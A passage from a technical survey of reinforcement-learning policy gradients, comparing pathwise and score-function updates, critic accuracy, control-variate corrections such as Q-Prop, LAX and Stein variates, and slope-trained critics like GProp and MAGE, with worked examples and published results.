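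Removing parts of REPPO one at a time gives more direct evidence. Removing the KL limit was the only single change that made REPPO perform worse than PPO. An accurate critic is therefore not enough if the actor can leave the region where the critic is accurate. Replacing the cross-entropy loss also clearly reduced performance at both batch sizes tested. Removing layer normalisation hurt performance only slightly with large batches and more with small ones. The auxiliary task helped on some tasks and hurt on others, but mattered more on average when data were scarce.

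*FastTD3* (2025), by contrast, keeps a large replay buffer. It is a version of TD3 with parallel simulation, large training batches and a critic that predicts a distribution of returns. With its default buffer of about 10.5 million transitions, it performed about as well as REPPO in tests by Voelcker and colleagues, although they ran it only five times per task. With a buffer of 32,768 transitions, its performance dropped sharply. It still did well on the easier tasks with few action dimensions but struggled on the harder ones.

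A critic can be accurate enough with either a large store of old data or large fresh batches combined with constrained updates and longer targets. Both approaches need a lot of experience. A real robot that acts 50 times a second would need about 44 minutes to collect one REPPO batch and more than 11 days of continuous movement to complete a run.

### Is it the critic or its gradient?

REPPO's results often count as evidence for pathwise gradients, but they combine the claim that learning a Q-function helps the actor with the claim that differentiating the Q-function helps more than using its values in a score-function update.

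Voelcker and colleagues separated the two with a pair of modified algorithms:

- The first keeps REPPO's critic, entropy bonus and KL limit, but multiplies the gradient of an action's log-probability by the critic's value. It draws the action from the current policy, so it needs no importance ratios.
- The second replaces the actor's objective with PPO's, which uses recorded actions, advantages estimated from returns, importance ratios and clipping.

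The score-function update with the critic did much better than the one with PPO's objective, which did slightly worse than ordinary PPO. The researchers attribute the improvement to the learned values and the lack of importance ratios. They also suggest that the variance of PPO's objective interfered with the automatic tuning of the entropy and KL weights.

This supports the first claim. It is weaker evidence for the second, because the paper plots the comparison without quantifying the remaining gap between the score-function and pathwise updates. The formula given for the score-function version also subtracts no baseline. In the quadratic example, leaving out the baseline raised the variance from about 8 to 114, so a gap in REPPO's favour could be partly due to the missing baseline.

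With a fixed critic, the pathwise and score-function updates have the same average, so differentiating the critic only reduces the number of sampled actions the actor needs. In the quadratic example with seven joints, matching one pathwise sample would take about 825 score-function samples with a baseline. Using a critic mainly saves data, because these extra samples are then evaluations of a neural network and need no new experience from the robot. Differentiating the critic mainly saves the computation those evaluations would take.

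The lower variance may matter less in practice because each update already averages over 2,048 states. FERPO, which uses its critic's values but not its gradients, scored about the same as REPPO on the benchmarks described earlier. For Gaussian policies trained in fast simulators, there is therefore a stronger case for learning a good Q-function than for differentiating it.

### Extracting a policy from a fixed critic

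Offline reinforcement learning makes it easier to study the actor separately from the critic. The agent learns from a fixed dataset and can't try new actions, so researchers can train a critic first and then compare several ways of turning it into a policy.

Park, Frans and colleagues (2024), in *Is Value Learning Really the Main Bottleneck in Offline RL?*, compared three such ways. Advantage-weighted regression (AWR) imitates the recorded actions but gives more weight to those the critic rates highly:

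$$\max_\pi\;\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim\text{data}}\Big[e^{\alpha(Q(s,a)-V(s))}\,\log\pi(a|s)\Big]$$

DDPG+BC follows the critic's slope, with a behaviour-cloning (BC) term that rewards staying close to the recorded actions:

$$\max_\pi\;\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim\text{data}}\Big[Q\big(s,\mu_\pi(s)\big)+\alpha\log\pi(a|s)\Big]$$

where $\mu_\pi(s)$ is the policy's mean action. The remaining method trains a policy to imitate the data, samples several actions from it, and takes the one with the highest critic value. It uses no derivative of the critic.

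They combined these with three ways of learning values. SARSA estimates the value of the behaviour in the dataset, IQL (implicit Q-learning) estimates the value of the best behaviour the data support, and contrastive RL estimates how likely an action is to lead to a given goal. They varied the amount of data for the critic and the policy separately, tuned each extraction method for each setting, and ran eight seeds. DDPG+BC did at least about as well as AWR in 15 of 16 settings. Five of them show the range:

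| Task | Value method | AWR | DDPG+BC | Best of several samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant in a maze, varying goals | Contrastive | 37 | 58 | 51 |
| Ant in a maze, one task | IQL | 12 | 17 | 24 |
| Cheetah, exploratory data | IQL | 71 | 101 | 77 |
| Cheetah, exploratory data | SARSA | 78 | 131 | 89 |
| Hopper | IQL | 53 | 52 | 43 |

On the cheetah, switching from AWR to DDPG+BC raised the score by 30 and 53 points, while changing the value method under AWR changed it by only 7. Park and colleagues conclude that the choice of extraction method often matters more than the choice of value method. They also found that policies often failed in states missing from the data, a problem that a better critic on the recorded states would not fix.

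The quadratic example shows why AWR can make little use of a good critic. Suppose the recorded torques centre on 0 with a standard deviation of 0.1, and the critic is exactly right that the best torque is 1. With $\alpha = 10$, AWR moves the mean to only 0.17. With $\alpha = 50$, the formula gives 0.5, but only about one recorded torque in 3.5 million is 0.5 or higher, so an ordinary dataset has none to imitate. Taking the best of 32 samples gives about 0.21 on average. With DDPG+BC, if the cloning penalty equals the squared distance from 0, the policy moves to 0.5, well outside the data.

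That freedom is also a risk. Suppose the critic has learned the correct slope at 0 but extends it as the straight line $2a$. If the cloning penalty is a tenth of the squared distance, DDPG+BC chooses a torque of 10, where the true value is −81. The cloning term limits how far the policy moves, as REPPO's KL limit does, but DDPG+BC gets no new data to correct the critic.

The comparison with AWR therefore doesn't isolate the benefit of differentiating the critic. AWR can only reweight recorded actions, whereas a score-function update could draw new actions from the policy and score them with the same critic. Such an update would have the same average as the pathwise one and could also move the policy beyond the recorded actions. The experiments show that an actor gains from moving beyond those actions, and that following the critic's slope is an effective way to do it.

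*Guided Flow Policy* (2025) still describes the pathwise method with a cloning term as the best performer in standard offline learning, based on earlier studies. Practice is more mixed, however. For example, *Recursive Value Learning for Long-Horizon Offline Goal-Conditioned RL* (2026) uses pathwise gradients in some environments and picks the best of several samples in others.

### When a learned model beats the true simulator

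The surrogate with the smallest error isn't always the most useful for learning. In *PWM*, Georgiev, Giridhar and colleagues (2024) studied gradients through a world model, a neural network that predicts the next state and reward. They argue that such a model should be smooth and lead to good solutions, even if that makes its predictions less accurate.

Their simplest example is a ball thrown at a fixed speed towards a wall. The learner chooses the angle to maximise the distance. The ball sticks to the wall if it hits, so the distance jumps at the angle where the ball just clears the top. They followed the gradient from the same starting angle on the true function and on two neural networks fitted to it. One network used rectified linear units (ReLU), and the other used SimNorm, which splits a layer's outputs into groups and turns each group into positive numbers that add up to 1.

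| Function differentiated | Model error | Gap to the best result |
|---|---|---|
| True function | 0 | 16.85 |
| ReLU network | 0.71 | 16.05 |
| SimNorm network | 1.13 | 3.47 |

The least accurate function gave by far the best solution. The ReLU network smoothed the jump but added a false peak that trapped the learner. This result comes from one function and one starting point, and a smooth network could just as easily have put its peak in the wrong place. But it shows that a surrogate's average error is a poor guide to where its gradient leads.

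Georgiev and colleagues then studied a chaotic double pendulum. Gradients through the learned models had lower variance and a higher signal-to-noise ratio than gradients through the true physics. This advantage lasted to longer prediction horizons with a model trained to predict 16 steps ahead than with one trained to predict three.

The full test used five simulated bodies, from a hopper to a humanoid with 152 muscles, with ten seeds each. The algorithm, PWM, differentiates through several steps of the world model and uses a learned value function for the rest. It reached higher final rewards than SHAC, which has a similar actor and critic but differentiates the true simulator. PWM did well except on the task with the most action dimensions, where it scaled poorly. It also started with a pre-trained world model, so the comparison covers the quality of the final policy, not the total data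 used.

PWM also outperformed TD-MPC2, which uses the same world model but trains its actor on the critic's slope alone and plans ahead while acting. This suggests a gradient through several predicted steps can be more useful than the critic's slope at the first action. But the two algorithms also train their critics and actors differently, so the length of the gradient path may not be the only cause.

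### Policies that generate an action in several steps

A Gaussian policy has one peak, so it can't represent a choice between going left and going right around an obstacle. Diffusion and flow policies can represent that choice. They turn random noise into an action over several steps, each of which uses a neural network. A pathwise update then has to pass the critic's slope back through all the steps, which brings back the long chain of derivatives.

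*Reinforcement Learning via Value Gradient Flow* (2026) describes this backpropagation as often unstable and compute-intensive. Several methods shorten the path. One approach trains a second policy that imitates the full policy but produces its action in a single step, although *Q-Flow* (2026) argues that this limits the behaviour the policy can represent. *DeFlow* (2026) leaves the flow policy as a model of the data and applies the critic's gradient only to a small correction of its output. *Test-Time Gradient Guidance of Flow Policies in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains the policy only by imitation and uses the critic's gradient to steer the flow steps when the robot acts.

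*OGPO* (Patil, Nakamoto and colleagues, 2026) uses the critic without differentiating it. It starts with a flow policy trained on demonstrations and learns a critic from a replay buffer. At each stored state, it samples a group of actions, scores them with the critic, subtracts the group's average score, and applies a PPO-style update to every generation step of the policy. On simulated manipulation tasks, OGPO learned steadily, while backpropagating the critic's value through the policy often failed catastrophically.

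The OGPO paper avoids backpropagation for two reasons. Gradients explode along the chain of generation steps, and the critic's slopes can be inaccurate. The experiment doesn't separate these two causes, but the first is more likely because pathwise and score-function updates have the same average. An inaccurate slope in the critic would therefore mislead a score-function update too, except for fine ripples, which the extra noise in OGPO's generation steps would smooth out.

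Another of their tests supports this view. They trained a policy to fit one object onto another, varying the inputs to the policy and the critic. Learning worked when the critic received the exact state, even if the policy received only images, but failed when the critic had to work from images. The policy update never differentiated the critic in these runs, so avoiding that gradient didn't protect the policy from a poor critic. Patil and colleagues later stabilised learning from images by updating the policy on an action only when their critics all estimated that it was better than average or all estimated that it was worse.

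Backpropagation through the chain doesn't always fail, either. Sanokowski, Patil and Khadiv (2026), in *Diffusion-Augmented Markov Decision Processes for Maximum Entropy Reinforcement Learning*, treat each generation step as a separate decision with its own value, so the gradient passes through only one step at a time. They compared a diffusion version of REPPO built this way with TruDi, which extends REPPO with backpropagation through the whole chain. Over twelve control tasks, their version learned faster at first, but TruDi reached a comparable final score. REPPO's KL limit and large batches may keep the long chain stable, though the comparison doesn't test this.

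More expressive policies can also make better use of a critic. In a task that involves pushing a T-shaped block into position, the diffusion version of REPPO succeeded in 98.3% of attempts and the Gaussian version in 84.5%, averaged over three training runs. The Gaussian policy almost always failed when the block started near the angle where the better direction of rotation changes.

The same paper also gives reason for caution about crediting the pathwise gradient for such results. On a walking task with the G1 humanoid robot, diffusion REPPO scored 21.1 with two generation steps and diffusion PPO scored −1.9. With eight steps, PPO scored 31.7 and REPPO 28.3. Sanokowski and colleagues trained the two for different numbers of interactions, so the final scores don't rank them fairly. But PPO, the score-function method, was at least competitive once the policy had enough generation steps.

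### Contacts and discrete actions

Patil and colleagues suggest that critics' slopes are particularly unreliable in contact-rich tasks, but this is still a conjecture, because the experiments they cite, by Suh and colleagues, measured the derivatives of simulators. A critic is a neural network fitted to expected returns, and it may smooth over the jumps that cause trouble in a simulator. Whether its slopes are then useful depends on how it smooths those jumps, as in the thrown-ball example.

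Results on contact-rich tasks are mixed. REPPO did well on many of the ManiSkill tasks, and its diffusion version succeeded at pushing the block, so contact alone doesn't rule out a pathwise actor. OGPO was strongest on precise manipulation tasks that reward only completion, and did less well on robot-hand tasks with frequent, informative rewards. This would fit the idea that slopes are more useful when rewards change gradually, but OGPO differs from its competitors in too many other ways to confirm it.

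With discrete actions, the particular advantage of pathwise gradients disappears. An agent that chooses between 18 joystick moves can't shift its choice slightly in the direction of a slope. It can, however, compute the expected value exactly:

$$\sum_a \pi_\theta(a|s)\,Q_w(s,a)$$

Computing the derivative of this sum with respect to the policy's parameters requires the critic's value for each action but not its slope. The derivative also has no sampling noise from the choice of action, so a pathwise estimator has no such variance to remove.

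Voelcker and colleagues built a discrete version of REPPO on this formula and compared it with PQN on ten Atari games. PQN learns a Q-function without a separate actor and mostly takes the action with the highest value, with some random exploration. A score of 1 corresponds to human performance:

| Summary of the scores | REPPO | PQN |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 2.98 (2.64 to 3.33) | 3.35 (3.00 to 3.76) |
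| Median | 1.68 (1.48 to 1.82) | 1.58 (1.48 to 1.71) |
| Interquartile mean | 1.64 (1.54 to 1.74) | 1.64 (1.58 to 1.71) |

The 95% confidence intervals, in brackets, overlap on every measure. The researchers think PQN may be slightly better overall, most likely because it adds explicit exploration noise. REPPO's critic needed a lower $\lambda$ here (0.65 instead of 0.95), probably because returns vary more in Atari games.

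## Can a correction term remove the bias?

The critic's error biases the pathwise gradient, but the agent also observes actual returns, which don't contain that error. A correction term uses these returns to estimate and cancel the bias. The corrected gradient is unbiased however wrong the critic is, but it brings back much of the noise that using a critic was meant to avoid.

### The corrected estimator

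The score-function gradient splits into a part that uses the critic and a part that uses the critic's error:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[Q^\pi\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[Q_w\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta\big] + \mathbb{E}\big[(Q^\pi - Q_w)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta\big]$$

With a fixed critic, the score-function and pathwise forms have the same average, so the pathwise form can replace the critic's part. In the other part, an observed return $R$ can replace $Q^\pi$. One sample then gives

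$$\hat g = \nabla_a Q_w(s,a)\,\nabla_\theta f_\theta(s,\epsilon) + \big(R - Q_w(s,a)\big)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a|s)$$

Here the *residual* is the return minus the critic's prediction, not the one-step residual of Wen and colleagues. On average, the correction exactly cancels the critic's bias, provided that the state, action and return come from the current policy and that the critic was fixed before the agent collected them. Statisticians call this use of the critic a *control variate*, a term with a known mean that is subtracted to reduce variance. The simplest kind is a state-only baseline, whose mean is zero.

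In the quadratic example, the true value is $-(a-1)^2$, the critic is $-(a-0.4)^2$, and the policy has $\mu = 0$ and $\sigma = 0.1$. The pathwise part is $0.8 - 0.2\epsilon$, which averages 0.8. The residual is $1.2a - 0.84$. Subtracting its value at the mean, −0.84, as a baseline gives a correction of $1.2\epsilon^2$, which averages 1.2. The sum averages 2, the true gradient, and its variance is $0.04 + 2.88 = 2.92$. The variance is 0.04 for the biased pathwise estimate and 8.15 for the plain score-function estimate with a baseline.

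Without the baseline, the corrected variance would be about 77. A constant value error does not affect the pathwise gradient, but it adds noise to the correction.

A fixed critic becomes less useful as the policy improves:

| Mean $\mu$ | True gradient | Critic's gradient | Corrected variance | Score-function variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 0.8 | 2.92 | 8.15 |
| 0.4 | 1.2 | 0 | 2.92 | 3.03 |
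| 0.7 | 0.6 | −0.6 | 2.92 | 0.87 |
| 1 | 0 | −1.2 | 2.92 | 0.15 |

The corrected learner passes the false peak at 0.4 and settles around 1. But beyond about 0.41, the critic adds variance instead of removing it, because its slope differs from the true slope by more than zero does.

These figures assume noiseless returns. Noise with a standard deviation of 1 adds $1/\sigma^2 = 100$ to both variances, raising them to 102.92 and 108.15. The correction then reduces the variance by only 5%, and even a perfect critic would reduce it by only 7.5%.

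### Q-Prop

*Q-Prop* (Gu, Lillicrap and colleagues, 2016) combined this correction with TRPO. It trained the critic on a replay buffer, as DDPG does, but updated the actor only with fresh data. It also replaced the critic with its tangent at the policy's mean action. Because the tangent is a straight line, its average gradient has an exact formula, so the pathwise part needs no sampled noise. In the example, the pathwise part is exactly 0.8, and the correction has to account for the true function's curvature, which gives a total variance of 3.03.

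A weight $\eta$ on the critic's contribution can reduce the variance further without adding bias, as long as it doesn't depend on the sampled action. The best weight in the example is 2.5, which rescales the critic's slope from 0.8 to the true 2 and leaves a variance of 0.15. The critic therefore needs only to correlate with the returns, not to match them. But estimating this weight from one action per state is very noisy. Gu and colleagues' "conservative" version simply uses the critic when its prediction and the observed advantage have the same sign, and ignores it otherwise. (Choosing the weight from the same sample introduces a little bias, about −0.05 in the example with noisy returns.)

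They compared conservative Q-Prop with TRPO and DDPG on seven simulated bodies. For five of them, the number of episodes needed to reach a set reward was:

| Task | Q-Prop | TRPO | DDPG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 4,975 | 13,825 | not reached |
| Half-cheetah | 20,785 | 26,370 | 600 |
| Hopper | 5,945 | 5,715 | 965 |
| Humanoid | 14,750 | over 30,000 | not reached |
| Walker | 3,685 | 18,875 | 2,125 |

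Q-Prop was faster than TRPO on six of the seven tasks. DDPG, which does not correct the bias, was the fastest on five but failed on the ant and the humanoid. Gu and colleagues also found DDPG much more sensitive to its settings, such as the scale of the rewards.

### Interpolated policy gradients

A partial correction removes part of the bias. Gu, Lillicrap and colleagues (2017), in *Interpolated Policy Gradient*, mixed the two gradients with a weight $\nu$ between 0 and 1:

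$$\nabla_\theta J \approx (1-\nu)\,\mathbb{E}\big[\hat A\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta\big] + \nu\,\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_\theta \bar Q_w(s)\big]$$

where $\hat A$ is an advantage estimated from returns and $\bar Q_w(s)$ is the critic's average value under the policy. Setting $\nu = 0$ gives the score-function gradient and $\nu = 1$ gives the gradient through the critic. The critic can also serve as a control variate in the score-function part, and Q-Prop is then the case $\nu = 0$.

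With $\nu = 0.2$, the gradient in the example averages 1.76, and the policy stops at a torque of 0.88, where the loss is 0.014. When the critic provides the whole gradient, the policy stops at 0.4, where the loss is 0.36. A small weight on the critic adds little loss because the final loss grows with the square of $\nu$. With the control variate, the variance is about 1.9.

Gu and colleagues bound the gap between the true performance of a new policy and the objective that the method optimises. With the control variate, the gap is at most

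$$\frac{\nu\,\delta}{1-\gamma} + \frac{2\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2}\Big(g_w\sqrt{D_{\text{data}}} + g_\pi\sqrt{D_{\text{new}}}\Big)$$

where $\delta$ is the critic's largest advantage error. $D_{\text{data}}$ and $D_{\text{new}}$ are the largest KL divergences from the current policy to the one that gathered the data and to the new one. The factors $g_w$ and $g_\pi$ are the new policy's largest average advantage in any state, according to the critic and in truth. With $\nu = 0.2$, $\delta = 0.1$ and $\gamma = 0.99$, the first term alone is 2. This bound concerns values, so like other value bounds it says little about the critic's slope.

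They averaged three runs per method and reported the best average test reward within 10,000 episodes. When the critic's gradient also used states from the current policy, the results were:

| Method | Half-cheetah | Ant | Walker | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRPO ($\nu = 0$) | 2,889 | 1,520 | 1,487 | 615 |
| Q-Prop | 4,178 | 3,374 | 2,832 | 1,423 |
| $\nu = 0.2$ | 3,356 | 4,237 | 3,047 | 1,231 |
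| $\nu = 0.2$ with control variate | 4,216 | 3,943 | 1,896 | 1,651 |
| $\nu = 1$ | 2,962 | 3,469 | 2,704 | 1,571 |

The results in the table are less clear-cut than Gu and colleagues' conclusion that $\nu = 0.2$ consistently outperformed Q-Prop and TRPO. That setting beat Q-Prop on only two of the four tasks without the control variate, and on three with it. Using the critic's gradient alone ($\nu = 1$) beat TRPO on all four, so the bias did less harm here than the variance. When the states for the critic's gradient came from the replay buffer instead, the $\nu = 1$ score rose to 4,767 on the half-cheetah but fell to 805 on the walker.

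### Stein control variates, LAX and RELAX

Q-Prop's tangent can't capture curvature in the critic. In late 2017, two groups independently replaced the tangent with a neural network and estimated the pathwise part by reparameterisation.

Liu, Feng and colleagues (2017), in *Action-Dependent Control Variates for Policy Optimization via Stein's Identity*, derived the estimator from Stein's identity, a form of the integration by parts used earlier. They describe it as a way to correct the bias of DDPG-style gradients. They added the control variate to PPO, fitting it either by regression on returns or by minimising the variance of the gradient. Averaged over three runs on the humanoid, the version that minimised variance with a general neural network scored 3,847, compared with 2,207 for PPO with its usual state-only baseline. On a task where the humanoid has to stand up, the scores were 143,314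 and 128,765, also averaged over three runs, though one of the six versions tested did worse than ordinary PPO.

*Backpropagation through the Void* (Grathwohl, Choi and colleagues, 2017) introduces LAX, which trains its surrogate only to reduce variance. The average of the corrected gradient doesn't depend on the surrogate, so any change to the surrogate that lowers the average squared gradient also lowers the variance. A single sample gives an unbiased estimate of the gradient of the variance with respect to the surrogate's weights.

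The surrogate with the lowest variance isn't necessarily the true Q-function. In the quadratic example, using the true $Q$ as the surrogate leaves only the pathwise term $2 - 0.2\epsilon$, which has variance 0.04. If the surrogate is 0.02 lower everywhere, the residual is 0.02 and the correction is $0.2\epsilon$, which cancels the noise in the pathwise term and makes the variance zero.

RELAX extends LAX to discrete actions. It treats each action as the result of rounding a continuous random variable, and differentiates the surrogate with respect to that variable. Grathwohl and colleagues compared both methods with A2C, a score-function algorithm with a state-only baseline. RELAX learned to balance a pole in 472 episodes, compared with 1,152 for A2C, and to land a simulated spacecraft in 68,712 episodes, compared with 162,374 for A2C. On a pendulum task with continuous actions, LAX needed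 2,067 episodes and A2C needed 6,243. The RELAX runs used a slightly biased sampler.

### Where the reported gains came from

*The Mirage of Action-Dependent Baselines in Reinforcement Learning* (Tucker, Bhupatiraju and colleagues, 2018) challenged the usual explanation of these results. It split the variance of a score-function gradient into three parts, due to the choice of state, the choice of action in that state, and all later randomness. A control variate that depends on the current state and action can reduce only the part due to the choice of action. In the quadratic example with noisy returns, the action part is 8.15 with a state-only baseline, and the part due to later randomness is 100.

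They measured the parts of the gradient's variance by drawing several actions and several continuations from the same state. On a simple point-mass task and on the humanoid, when the gradient used full discounted returns, most of the variance came from later events, so even an ideal action-dependent control variate would have made little difference. Replacing part of each return with learned state values reduced the variance from later events, and an ideal control variate would then have helped. But the learned action-dependent control variates did no better than learned state-only baselines, and both were far from ideal.

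Tucker and colleagues then examined the published code to find out why the methods had still learned faster. The code for Q-Prop and interpolated gradients divided the correction term by the standard deviation of the residuals in the batch, but left the critic's gradient unscaled. Suppose that standard deviation is 5 in the quadratic example. The gradient then averages $0.8 + 1.2/5 = 1.04$ instead of 2, while its variance falls from about 2,500 to 100. Noisier returns give the correction term less weight, so the update relies more on the critic.

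This bias affected performance. Over ten runs each on the half-cheetah and the humanoid, the original Q-Prop code outperformed TRPO, but a version that scaled both terms did no better than TRPO.

Liu and colleagues reported that the Stein control variate reduced variance by up to six orders of magnitude, but Tucker and colleagues found that the comparison used a poorly fitted value function. Adding a state-only baseline reduced the variance by a similar amount. The code also fitted the control variate to the current batch before using it on that batch, which introduces bias. A sufficiently flexible network could match every return exactly, leaving no residuals and only the biased pathwise gradient. The biased version did best on the humanoid but was unstable on the half-cheetah. Without this bias, the action-dependent and state-only versions performed equally well.

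Tucker and colleagues found two bugs in the LAX code. It measured the variance of an estimator that neither LAX nor the baseline used, and it gave the two methods different advantage estimators. After fixing both bugs, they saw no improvement over the baseline on the pendulum.

Improving the ordinary value function helped more. A version that accounts for the time left in a run beat both kinds of baseline on the half-cheetah, walker and humanoid tasks without adding bias.

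### How the authors responded

Four of Q-Prop's five authors are also authors of the critical paper, so on Q-Prop there is little left to dispute.

Grathwohl and colleagues acknowledged the bug, fixed it and reran their experiments. Their threefold speed-up on the pendulum comes from the corrected code, so it conflicts with Tucker and colleagues' result on the same task. Tuning may explain some of the difference, because Grathwohl and colleagues chose the fastest of up to 24 settings for LAX but of only nine for A2C.

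Liu and colleagues mentioned the bias from reusing a batch and tested its effect. They fitted the control variate to data from earlier batches instead, which removes this bias, and saw no improvement on the hopper or the walker. They suggest that stopping the fit early had prevented overfitting. The test shows that the bias did little harm on those tasks, but it does not show whether the method's advantage depended on the bias.

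### Later work on control variates

An action's return also depends on many later actions, and a control variate can account for those too. *ABC* (Pan, Draye and Schölkopf, 2026) subtracts the estimated advantage of every later action from the return, as the earlier method TrajCV does in a different form. Under the current policy, each of these advantages averages to zero whatever came before, so subtracting them adds no bias. If the environment is deterministic and the estimates are exact, subtracting them removes all the noise from later events. That noise was the largest part of the variance in Tucker and colleagues' measurements with full returns.

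Language models are a natural application, because adding a word fragment to a text has no random consequences. On mathematics problems, ABC performed about as well as Dr. GRPO, a critic-free method that compares several answers to the same question. ABC needed only 100 updates, but its critic had first trained on about 8.2 million stored solutions. ABC also sums over the possible next fragments instead of differentiating the critic with respect to an action.

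*Variance-Optimal Control Variates for Learning with Black-box Feedback* (Zhao, Zhang and Wang, 2026) shows that even an exact Q-function can be a poor control variate when several decisions share parameters. In the paper's example, a single parameter sets the probability of heads for two coins, and the reward is 1 if both land heads. With fair coins, REINFORCE has a variance of 12/64. The exact Q-function reduces it to 3/64, and adding another unbiased correction reduces it to zero. The paper also reports lower variance and better learning on three tasks with discrete outputs.

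When actions have several continuous dimensions, a simpler option needs no pathwise term. *Off-OAB* (2024) gives each action dimension a baseline that depends on all the other dimensions, which adds no bias if the policy samples the dimensions independently. In the earlier example with seven joints, an exact baseline of this kind would cut the variance for each joint from about 33 to 8.15.

### Why most pathwise algorithms accept the bias

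The correction requires returns from the current policy, but the replay buffers of DDPG, TD3 and SAC hold data from earlier policies. Correcting the gradient with this data would require multiplying importance ratios for the stored action and every later one, and the variance of that product grows quickly with the number of actions. Q-Prop therefore updates its actor using only data from the current policy.

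The correction also fails for deterministic policies, because it uses the score function. It does almost as badly for nearly deterministic policies. At $\sigma = 0.01$, the same noise in the returns adds 10,000 to the variance instead of 100.

REPPO collects fresh data, but it makes 512 updates from each batch. After the first update, the recorded actions no longer come from the current policy, so a correction would need importance ratios too. REPPO instead uses the returns to improve the critic, and the improvement carries over to later updates, whereas a correction uses each return only for the current update. However, a correction also removes errors that more training wouldn't fix, such as those of a critic that can't represent the right shape.

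Whether the correction is worth the extra noise depends on the size of the critic's error and the number of samples. In the quadratic example with noisy returns, the wrong critic's slope is off by 1.2, and the corrected gradient has a lower mean squared error than the biased one with 72 or more samples per update. If the slope were off by only 0.1, this would take about 10,000 samples per update.

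## Can the critic be given the right slope, or the actor do without it?

A correction term cancels the critic's error in the actor's update without changing the critic. Some researchers instead try to prevent the error by training the critic's slope as well as its value. Others leave the slope untrained and update the actor from the critic's values alone. Both groups object that ordinary TD learning never trains the slope directly, but their methods remove different errors.

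### A separate network for the slope

A compatible critic must be fitted to the true action-gradients. Earlier compatible critics could not meet this condition, and Balduzzi and Ghifary designed their 2015 algorithm, GProp, to address it. No samples of these gradients are available, but exploration noise carries some information about them. If a slightly larger torque brings a slightly better return, the slope is probably positive.

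GProp uses three networks. The actor $\mu$ chooses the action, the critic $Q$ estimates the value of that action, and a third network $G$, the "deviator", outputs the slope. The agent applies $\mu(s) + \epsilon$, where $\epsilon$ is Gaussian noise, and computes

$$\xi = r + \gamma\,Q\big(s',\mu(s')\big) - Q\big(s,\mu(s)\big) - G(s)\cdot\epsilon$$

This is the usual TD error minus the change in value that the deviator predicts for the noise. The critic trains on $\xi$, the deviator trains on $\xi\epsilon$, and the actor follows $G$.

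In a one-step version of the quadratic example, $Q(a) = -(a-1)^2$, the mean torque is 0, and the critic correctly gives −1 there. If the deviator starts at 0 and the noise is 0.1, the return is −0.81 and $\xi = 0.19$. The product $\xi\epsilon$ is positive, so the deviator's output rises. Noise of −0.1 gives a return of −1.21 and $\xi = -0.21$, so the product is positive again. Once the deviator's output reaches the true slope of 2, the products for these two noise values are −0.001 and 0.001, which cancel.

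Balduzzi and Ghifary proved a form of compatibility for networks of linear and rectified linear units, treating each unit of the actor as a small actor of its own. They also designed a test of slope accuracy from recordings of two robot arms. Their algorithm, GProp, received the position, speed and acceleration of seven joints and had to output the seven matching torques. Its only feedback was the distance between its output and the correct torques, without the direction of the error. It performed nearly as well as methods trained on the correct torques. On a simulated octopus arm, it had the best results reported at the time.

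The robot-arm test favours GProp because the reward is immediate and exact. When returns are noisy, GProp has to estimate the slope by fitting a line to them, which introduces the sampling error described earlier. The deviator can pool data across states and updates, but it gets information about the slope no faster than a score-function method with a good baseline does. Reducing the exploration noise $\epsilon$ makes the estimate more local but also slows the deviator's learning, because $\epsilon$ multiplies every update.

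### MAGE: training the slope through a learned model

MAGE, the algorithm in *How to Learn a Useful Critic?*, uses a single kind of critic and trains its slope. The paper's bound on the policy-gradient error depends on the error in the critic's slope, so MAGE tries to minimise the slope error directly. Because the true slope is unknown, MAGE uses a one-step target in its place, much as TD learning does for values.

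The TD error is $\delta = r(s,a) + \gamma Q(s',\pi(s')) - Q(s,a)$. A change in the action changes the reward, the next state and the critic's prediction, so the derivative has three parts:

$$\nabla_a\delta = \frac{\partial r}{\partial a} + \gamma\,\frac{\partial s'}{\partial a}\,\frac{d\,Q(s',\pi(s'))}{ds'} - \frac{\partial Q(s,a)}{\partial a}$$

Suppose one more newton-metre of torque lowers the immediate reward by 0.4 and adds 0.2 units of speed. Each unit of speed raises the estimated value at the next state by 5. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the target slope is $-0.4 + 0.99 \times 0.2 \times 5 = 0.59$. If the critic's slope is 0.2, the slope of the TD error is $0.59 - 0.2 = 0.39$, and training should reduce that difference.

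A recorded transition contains the next state but not $\partial s'/\partial a$, the effect that a different torque would have had. MAGE gets this from a learned model of the dynamics. The main version builds on TD3 and works as follows:

1. The agent acts and stores the transition. It regularly retrains eight networks, each of which predicts a Gaussian distribution over the next state.
2. It draws stored states, computes the current actor's action in each, and samples the next state from one of the eight networks.
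3. It computes the TD error and differentiates it with respect to the action, going back through the model, the actor and the critic.
4. It adjusts the critic's weights to reduce $\|\nabla_a\delta\| + \lambda|\delta|$, with $\lambda = 0.2$.
5. It updates the actor in the usual way, by following the critic's slope.

The agent updates the critic ten times per environment step. Each update requires a derivative of a derivative, which is practical to compute because an action has only a few dimensions.

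The term $\lambda|\delta|$ is the ordinary TD error, and MAGE fails without it. On the pendulum, the critic's slope quickly fell to nearly zero for every state and action when $\lambda = 0$, even though the test used the true dynamics in place of the learned model. The paper doesn't explain why, but one possible reason is that the slope loss doesn't train the critic on how value varies from state to state, while the ordinary TD error does. Adding any function of the state alone to the critic leaves its action-gradient unchanged, but the slope targets depend on how value varies between states because they include the value at the next state.

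### What MAGE gained

Dyna-TD3 is the most informative comparison because it uses the same learned model and number of updates as MAGE but trains the critic only on the TD error. Averaged over five runs, MAGE learned at least as fast as Dyna-TD3, TD3 and a version of TD3 with ten updates per step on every task tested, over the first 100,000 environment steps. Dyna-TD3 had no consistent advantage over TD3 with ten updates per step, so the model's extra data alone don't explain MAGE's speed.

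MAGE's main advantage is that it needs fewer steps of experience. On the half-cheetah, it scored 9,661 after 3 million steps, with a spread of 2,821 between runs. TD3 scored 9,637, with a spread of 859, but took 10 million steps. Dyna-TD3 scored 8,373 after 3 million. Training MAGE takes about twice as long as training Dyna-TD3, so the method makes most sense when experience is harder to get than computation, as on a real robot.

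In these experiments MAGE also had access to the exact reward function and could differentiate it. Replacing that function with a learned one reduced performance only slightly on the standard tasks. On a pushing task, a smaller model did not reduce performance, but a much smaller one, a single two-layer network, lowered the return.

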